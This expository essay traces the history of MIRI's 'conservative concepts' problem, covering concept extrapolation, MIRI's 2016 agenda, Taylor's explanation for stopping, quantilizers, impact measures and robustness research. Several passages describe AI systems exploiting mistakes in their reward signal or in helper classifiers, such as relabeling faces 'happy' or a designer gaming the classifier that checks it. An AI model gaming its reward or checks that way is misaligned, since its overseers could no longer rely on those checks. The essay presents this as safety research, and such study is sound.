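*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and start it again. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths. The primer's term for this breakdown is "model splintering". Concept extrapolation is the attempt to carry a concept over to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

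A conservative concept of death would work well in the surgeons' case, because it would require everything the old examples had in common, and a patient who wakes up the next day doesn't qualify. But an AI tasked with preventing deaths might face a patient whose brain has died while a ventilator keeps the heart beating. This patient doesn't match the old examples either, so the AI would count the case as a success. Narrowing a concept is cautious when the concept describes what a system should produce, as with burritos, but it lets more harm through when the concept describes what the system should prevent. For preventing deaths, the cautious choice would be a narrow concept of being alive.

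Keeping a concept narrow can also preserve an injustice. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong described how people went from the statement that all men are created equal to giving women the vote, which he considered a successful extrapolation. A learner that stayed close to what the statement's writers had in mind would have left women out.

A concept can often be extended in more than one way. Armstrong described a system trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". The face and the word always agree in training, so the reward could be for either. If the system later learns to change the words, it can write "happy" on an unsmiling face. He and his colleagues published a benchmark in which a system has to detect that two such features no longer agree and produce several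 possible interpretations of its reward.

Researchers also found that unlabeled data can help identify which candidate features to consider. Suppose each picture shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, and in training both are zeros or both are ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but hundreds of other details, such as the upper left curve of either zero, would predict the label equally well. If the system then sees unlabeled pictures with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, which makes them the useful candidates.

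This approach partly answers a question that the definition of a conservative concept left open, since a learner can use clues in the data to decide which properties to treat as separate, without anyone listing them. The system still doesn't learn which of those properties people care about. It also needs examples in which the properties occur separately, but Yudkowsky worried about edge cases that might not exist until a powerful system creates them.

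Armstrong was more hopeful about how much a system could infer. If a system learns from videos of happy people, the goal that best fits its training is to produce more of those videos. He strongly believed that the system could also find the goal of making real people happy fairly easily, because a good model of the world would already include the fact that people cause the videos. Developers might then rule out the first goal and use the second. He said he hadn't proved this, and he thought experiments would show better than theory how often extrapolation succeeds. Franklin and colleagues also explain the idea and recommend retraining and varied tests, but they report no experiment of their own.

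A system could extend its concepts and still be cautious. While it doesn't know whether the face or the word matters, it can accept only smiling pictures labeled "happy", just as the Lavaland robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed. Once a person tells it which one matters, it can drop the other requirement.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

A single query of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found no work from 2025 or 2026 that uses the term "conservative concepts" or teaches a system a deliberately narrow goal concept. One query is weak evidence that no such work exists. Researchers may have published it elsewhere or studied the same problem under another name, such as outlier detection or errors in reward models.

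The query's only result from those two years was *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which examines why concepts form, split, merge and get new names as experience accumulates. It suggests that one person can pass a concept to another through a small "seed", because both live in the same world and can fill in the rest. This may explain why five burritos are usually enough to show a person what a burrito is, but it doesn't address what happens when a system searches for the strangest object that fits. The query also returned an earlier paper, *Concept Alignment* (2024), in which Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. They want a machine's concepts to match people's, whereas a conservative concept is deliberately narrower than the human one.

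The AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, has a tag for the subject, *Conservatism (AI)*. The tag's page is a stub that lists seven posts, including three by Byrnes, two by Michael Cohen and one by Turner. The newest is from around 2022, and none has "conservative concepts" in its title. LessWrong keeps the text of Yudkowsky's original article on a separate page, *conservative concept*.

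*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) continues the research on conservative actions by extending Turner's penalty so that it can use any scoring function in place of estimates of how well the system could pursue other goals. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty, λ, as the system runs, whereas Turner and colleagues had set it in advance. The adjustment uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping an error rate near a chosen level. This gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes happen over a long run, which is useful when mistakes are tolerable and the system makes many decisions. The guarantee is weaker than what Taylor and colleagues wanted, because a low long-run rate still allows an irreversible mistake.

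## Why little direct follow-up appeared

Most of the later work on cautious systems came from outside the MIRI program that had posed the conservative concepts problem. That program slowed within a year of publishing its agenda, and Jessica Taylor, who led it, publicly explained why she had stopped working on it. She discusses the agenda's eight problems together and never mentions conservative concepts, so applying her explanation to that problem requires some inference.

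### MIRI's plans and results

In August 2016, MIRI named five people it expected to make progress on the new agenda: Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, predicted modest progress by the end of the year. He found it harder to say whether there would be big breakthroughs, because the program was so new.

Five people were few for eight open problems, and not all five were full-time staff. MIRI had seven technical staff that autumn and planned to spend about half of its research effort on the agenda. If three or four people had divided the problems evenly, each problem would have had at most half of one person's time, plus some help from outside associates such as Armstrong.

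Soares scored progress in each of MIRI's research areas from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI published the scores and his forecasts in *2017 Updates and Strategy* in April 2017.

| Research area | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
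| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first three areas belong to the older, more mathematical agenda of 2014 and cover reasoning about unproven mathematical statements, learning about a world that the learner is part of, making decisions, and trusting the reasoning of a smarter system. MIRI classified most of the machine-learning agenda under the last two areas, though it said the fit was loose. Progress in both of those areas fell short of the forecast for 2016, and Soares expected only limited progress in 2017.

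These scores are a rough guide. Soares was grading his own organization, and he scored each area by its largest technical result, so several small results on conservative concepts wouldn't have raised a score. The two areas also include problems from the 2014 agenda. Still, he clearly thought the machine-learning program achieved less than he had hoped.

MIRI also announced in an update that it would keep some new, exploratory research private until at least late 2017. It wanted to avoid speeding up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to spare researchers from weighing the risks of each result. Someone at MIRI could therefore have worked on conservative concepts without publishing anything. But the same update describes Taylor and two colleagues working instead on how to stop a reasoning procedure from producing subsystems with their own goals.

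The 2017 update is also evidence that MIRI still considered the agenda important. Its senior staff now thought that AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected, and that it was more likely than they had previously believed to resemble the machine learning of the day. In the discussion of MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, a respondent from the organization had described the agenda as a plan for roughly this case, with little time left and systems not much better understood than existing ones. The agenda should therefore have become more urgent as the case came to seem more likely. Soares nevertheless forecast limited progress, which suggests that he doubted whether researchers could make headway on the problems.

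By the end of the year, MIRI no longer presented the agenda as a separate part of its research. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) reported that its recent work had focused heavily on decision theory and related questions. It put most of the machine-learning agenda under "robust delegation", the study of how one agent can safely hand a task to another. It also mentioned that more research staff than usual had left that year. Yet MIRI still thought the most likely route to a good future was through AI systems that carry out limited tasks, and researchers had intended conservative concepts for such systems.

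MIRI changed course again in 2023, when it began to put policy and public communication ahead of research because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Soares and Yudkowsky had by then concluded that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. This change helps explain why MIRI didn't return to the conservative concepts problem, but it came too late to explain why work stopped.

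### Taylor's explanation

In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, Taylor (2017) explained why she had stopped working on "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS). The *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed the post among MIRI's new research on 16 June, so it probably dates from that month or shortly before. Taylor said she was speaking for herself, not for MIRI or the others involved.

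She thought progress was slow mainly because the problems were very difficult. She had chosen them mostly because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong intuition that anyone could make progress on them. She typically included a problem because an existing method had a known flaw and she had a vague reason to think something better was possible, for instance that people manage it somehow.

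The conservative concepts problem fits this description well. The flawed method is building whatever a classifier rates most highly, and the reason for hope is that people seem to know what an ordinary screwdriver is. This match is an inference, since Taylor's example of a flawed method was using a reward signal for environmental goals.

She contrasted these problems with the ones in the 2014 agenda, where researchers had felt strongly that a solution ought to exist. One of that agenda's successes was logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* (Demski, 2017) explained the standard it has to meet: if the probabilities are used as prices in a betting market, no betting strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast may keep winning against them forever. Researchers who propose a new algorithm can try to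 prove that it meets this standard, and others can check the proof.

Taylor found that most of the machine-learning problems had no comparably clear standard for a good solution. For environmental goals, she wasn't sure there was even a recognizable mathematical statement of the problem.

Conservative concepts have the same difficulty. A standard modeled on the one for logical induction would require that no search of a given power ever finds an object that the concept accepts and the operators would reject. But "the operators would reject" has no mathematical definition, and supplying one would mean solving much of the goal specification problem. The agenda had also left open whether conservative concepts are a natural kind. Taylor's explanation is therefore well supported for conservative concepts, although she didn't apply it to them.

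She also said that she strongly preferred theory to experiment, and that the problems had turned out to be poorly suited to purely theoretical work. People with different skills might have done better. MIRI started hiring software engineers in 2017 to test safety ideas related to machine learning. But Demski, who had joined MIRI that summer, saw serious obstacles to such experiments, because many of the failures that worry alignment researchers barely appear in weak systems or look easy to fix there. Conservative concepts were a partial exception, since adversarial examples already showed that a classifier could confidently accept the wrong thing.

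The lack of a clear problem statement also made it harder for other people to help. Demski wrote that MIRI struggled to explain what it needed, even to mathematically skilled people who wanted to contribute. When finding the problem statement is most of the work, he said, "it's not easy to outsource the intellectual labor". A graduate student could run an experiment from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but one who chose conservative concepts would first have had to decide what counted as success.

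MIRI was also making less effort to recruit such people. After "Concrete Problems" appeared, MIRI spent less time on outreach to AI researchers in general and more on working with those it already knew at OpenAI, Google Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere. Taylor had originally seen the agenda's accessibility to outsiders as a significant point in its favor. By 2017 she put less weight on this, because she thought people outside the field were worse at telling good alignment research from bad.

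### Time spent on other problems

Taylor wrote that although she officially led the program, she "mostly did other things". In September 2016 she worked on logical induction, and in November and December on why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. From January to April she worked first on induction procedures that produce harmful subsystems, then on strategy and how groups form beliefs. She considered most of this time well spent, but said it had made the official story "somewhat misleading". MIRI's statement that half its research effort would go to the agenda is therefore a poor measure of the work people did.

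Writing the agenda had also taken time. In a Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum that October, someone asked MIRI (2016) about its biggest mistake of the past year. One reply was that MIRI had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals, such as the machine-learning agenda.

Taylor's absence is well documented, but it partly resulted from the difficulty she described. She suggested that she kept finding other work more appealing because the agenda's problems were so hard. Her absence also doesn't explain why her colleagues, or anyone outside MIRI, didn't take up conservative concepts after she stopped working on them. Her work on the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky may have been relevant, since the two disagreed about whether researchers needed to study conservative concepts separately.

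### The work on ambiguity

Taylor reported having concrete ideas for only one problem on the agenda, inductive ambiguity identification, which she pursued with Ryan Carey's help. She had outlined one approach to it in the talk that MIRI published in February 2017.

A learner starts with *Q*, a set of probabilities for the possible labeling rules. *Q* is wrong in some unknown way, and *P* is the set of probabilities it should have had. The learner has to do almost as well, on average under *P*, as if it had known *P* from the start. This is hopeless if *Q* can be wrong in any way at all, so Taylor assumed that for every rule *f*,

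*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*) / *k*,

where *k* is a fixed number. She called this a "grain of truth".

Suppose *k* is 100 and *P* assigns 20% probability to the rule "a burrito is edible food that contains no iodine-131". *Q* then has to assign that rule at least 0.2%. The learner may begin almost certain that isotopes don't matter, but it can't rule out that they do, so it may still have reason to ask before serving an unusual burrito. If *Q* assigned the rule zero probability, the learner couldn't recover from its mistake.

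In the talk, Taylor said early results suggested that a learner could do fairly well under this assumption and avoid catastrophic behavior in at least some settings. By June she thought the work on ambiguity was probably a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident.

This setback had some bearing on conservative concepts, because one method the agenda suggested was to accept only unambiguous positives, which requires a learner to recognize ambiguity. That method was also one of the few with a strong guarantee. But the agenda suggested several other methods that didn't depend on recognizing ambiguity, and there is no sign that the program pursued those far enough for them to fail. In the talk, Taylor described conservative concepts as only "an initial idea" for dealing with edge cases.

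Cohen and Hutter's 2020 guarantee for a pessimistic agent depends on a similar assumption about the true model of the world.

### Why quantilizers and impact measures received more formal work

The shortage of staff and MIRI's turn to private research can't fully explain why conservative concepts received less attention than quantilizers and impact measures. Those two ideas came from the same circle of researchers and went through the same changes at MIRI, but researchers still proved theorems about quantilizers and tested both ideas in games or grid worlds.

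Part of the difference is mathematical. A quantilizer's bound holds for every cost that is never negative, so nobody has to specify which outcomes are harmful. An equally general guarantee for a concept would require everything it accepts to be harmless under every such cost that treats the training examples as harmless. But for any new burrito, there is a cost that equals 1 for that burrito and 0 for everything else, so the concept would have to reject it. The same applies to every other new burrito, so the concept would accept only the training examples.

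A quantilizer avoids this problem because its guarantee is weaker. It may still choose a harmful burrito, but at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution would. A concept that only sorts burritos into members and non-members has no such rate for comparison. To get a useful guarantee, researchers would have to limit it to realistic harms, which means specifying which differences between burritos matter.

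Other formal results on caution avoided the need to describe harm. Turner and colleagues used randomly generated goals instead of a list of bad side effects, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers any event that has never happened before. Conservative concepts were also meant to work without a description of harm, but they still need a good measure of closeness to the examples.

Impact measures had no agreed mathematical object, so having one isn't the whole explanation. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) described how to measure impact as "a major open question", although researchers had already proposed penalties on impact. They could write a candidate penalty as a term to subtract from a reward, then look for cases where it failed. In a grid world, anyone could see whether the system had broken a vase. Because the formulas were precise enough to be shown wrong,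 other people could work on improving them.

Taylor proposed a formula of this kind for burritos in 2015, called "bits of unnaturalness", and Armstrong used the example of a radioactive burrito to point out a possible flaw in it in 2017. The exchange resembled the early work on impact measures, but it doesn't seem to have led to a better measure of unnaturalness.

Quantilizers also grew partly out of that same work on burritos. The part of the problem that researchers could treat mathematically got its own name and became an approach to mild optimization, while the harder question of which departures from the examples are safe remained under "conservative concepts." Comparing conservative concepts with mild optimization therefore exaggerates how badly researchers neglected the former.

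Impact measures also had an institutional advantage. Everitt and colleagues noted that researchers at both DeepMind and OpenAI had listed negative side effects as a problem in their own agendas, so someone at either organization could study side effects as part of an established program. FHI, the Oxford research institute that organized a 2016 colloquium series on AI safety with MIRI, reported that participants discussed an idea for testing low-impact agents using a second system trained as an adversary of the first. The same report mentions a lot of discussion of MIRI's forthcoming agenda but gives no similar idea for conservative concepts.

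There is a gap in formal work, but it is not enormous. Taylor's paper on quantilizers appeared in 2015, and Soares gave error tolerance a score of 1 that year. If he counted the paper toward that score, he considered even this result limited progress.

### How a 2018 review classified the problem

Everitt, Lea and Hutter's review of AGI safety research includes a chart comparing MIRI's two agendas with those of several other groups. The chart lists "conservative concepts" only under MIRI's machine-learning agenda.

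The reviewers then described seven groups of problems that appeared in more than one agenda, including value specification, security and safe learning. They also listed less obvious problems that had received comparatively little attention, such as an AI creating further agents to help it. Neither list includes conservative concepts. The reviewers did include informed oversight, another of MIRI's eight problems, because they connected it with research on making AI decisions understandable.

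The rest of the review discusses parts of the conservative concepts problem in separate sections. It covers adversarial examples under security and the robot that treats its designer's reward function as evidence under value specification. The value specification section also covers quantilizers and impact measures, in a passage on side effects.

The closest parallel is in research on safe learning. Everitt and colleagues reported that a standard game-playing system makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. In a 2017 experiment, researchers had a person label dangerous actions and trained a neural network to recognize them. The network could then override the system whenever it classified an action as too dangerous. This prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant share in more complex ones.

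A detector of this kind learns only about dangers that someone has labeled, like a burrito learner shown examples of poisoned burritos. But it addressed a related problem with methods that machine-learning researchers already knew how to test.

The review is better evidence of what researchers had worked on by 2018 than of why. It also partly reflects its authors' interests, since Everitt had co-written one of the papers it cites on quantilization. But a reader using it to choose a research topic would have found several relevant fields and no discussion of conservative concepts as a separate problem.

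### Research under other names

Another possible explanation is that machine-learning researchers were already studying the more tractable parts of the problem. Someone at MIRI, evidently Taylor, considered this possibility during the October 2016 question session. The respondent called the agenda's topics "quite neglected" but said that other people might eventually research some of them anyway, perhaps significantly later. The respondent gave several reasons for going ahead, including the chance to "seed" the field with good work for others to build on. In the same discussion, Soares described MIRI's overall strategy as "do research that we think others won't do".

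Some of the topics did become established research areas. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented four problems as ready for research. The first two were robustness (withstanding hazards) and monitoring (identifying hazards). Two of the paper's four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written "Concrete Problems", and a third, Nicholas Carlini, had helped propose the contest that pitted attackers against bird-or-bicycle classifiers.

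Someone who wanted to know why classifiers accept strange inputs could therefore work on robustness, a large field with its own datasets and benchmarks. One can reasonably infer that this drew people away from MIRI's version of the question. But these sources show only that the alternative existed, and none describes a researcher who considered conservative concepts and chose robustness instead.

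The explanation also covers only part of the problem. Research on robustness and monitoring usually studies how a system handles inputs that someone else supplies, whereas a system asked to make a burrito chooses what to make. Few researchers had a reason to study that case while no AI system could search a wide range of physical designs and build the one it selected.

### Learning from feedback and from text

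New training methods may also have made learning a goal from a fixed set of labeled objects seem less useful. This is an inference from what developers began to do instead, as no source here gives it as a reason for the lack of follow-up.

The change had begun by the time Taylor stopped. Everitt and colleagues described a method from a 2017 paper led by Christiano, in which people compare short video clips of a system's behavior and the system learns a reward function from their choices. In related work, about 15 minutes of human feedback was enough to teach a system to play the Atari game *Bowling*. The burrito learner gets its examples once and then has to extend the concept by itself, whereas with feedback, people can keep judging new behavior as the system discovers it.

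The reviewers thought this might be preferable, because data collected before a system is in use may not cover situations it encounters much later. It was also close to Christiano's proposal, in his debate with Yudkowsky, that a system should learn from a judge. Experiments soon supported Christiano's approach, at least for tasks that people could judge, but there were none to support Yudkowsky's, and MIRI's main theorist on the problem had moved on.

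A person can now ask a language model for a burrito recipe in words, and the model has already learned a detailed concept of burritos from human writing. But these models came into wide use several years after Taylor's program had stalled, so they can help explain why few people returned to the problem but not why it was neglected early on.

Language models haven't removed the underlying difficulty, because developers often train them against reward models, which are learned concepts with exploitable mistakes.

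### Whether the problem was absorbed or abandoned

This continuing difficulty supports a more favorable reading of the record, that researchers dropped the name "conservative concepts" but kept working on the problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organization FAR AI, also supports this reading. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system use other AI systems to help train it or check its work. The essay argues that these plans will fail if the main system exploits mistakes in its helpers, and that the helpers are likely to be exploitable because even superhuman game-playing programs are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

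The burrito problem has the same structure, with the burrito designer as the main system and the classifier that decides what counts as a burrito as its helper. The 2023 essay treats exploitable helpers as a threat to most alignment proposals, so the concern behind conservative concepts became more prominent in the seven years after MIRI's agenda.

Robustness researchers may have developed similar ideas independently rather than absorbing them from MIRI's agenda. Goodfellow and colleagues published their work on adversarial examples in 2014, and the agenda cited it as evidence that edge cases were a real problem. Robustness researchers therefore already knew that a search could find a classifier's mistakes. Christiano may have brought some ideas from the agenda into the field, since he debated the burrito problem and later co-wrote the proposal for the bird-and-bicycle contest. But the proposal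 doesn't cite the agenda, and its idea of a classifier that abstains could have come from the older research on adversarial examples alone.

Later researchers also pursued conservative concepts less often than the concern that motivated them. Robustness researchers mostly want a classifier to be right about an entire category, including its unusual members, whereas a conservative concept deliberately excludes many of those members. The contest is one of the few later proposals with a similar tradeoff, since it let classifiers abstain on some ordinary pictures.

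Within MIRI, the burrito example soon came to illustrate a different problem, mild optimization. Demski wrote that the machine-learning agenda roughly corresponded to what he called robust optimization, and that a superintelligent AI asked for burritos shouldn't leave "a universe tiled with burritos". Those burritos may all be safe to eat, so the AI can have a sound concept of a burrito and still fail to optimize mildly.

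In 2017 Taylor still recommended the agenda paper to people new to AI safety, as a list of problems and an example of a valuable way of thinking about alignment, though one that had proved difficult to develop further. She had come to believe that some of the central problems were philosophically as well as mathematically hard, so formalizing researchers' existing ideas would fail because those ideas were confused. Her examples were environmental goals and two problems about reasoning. If conservative concepts are hard in the same way, a larger team or a better-funded program might have produced more papers in 2016 without getting much closer to a definition.
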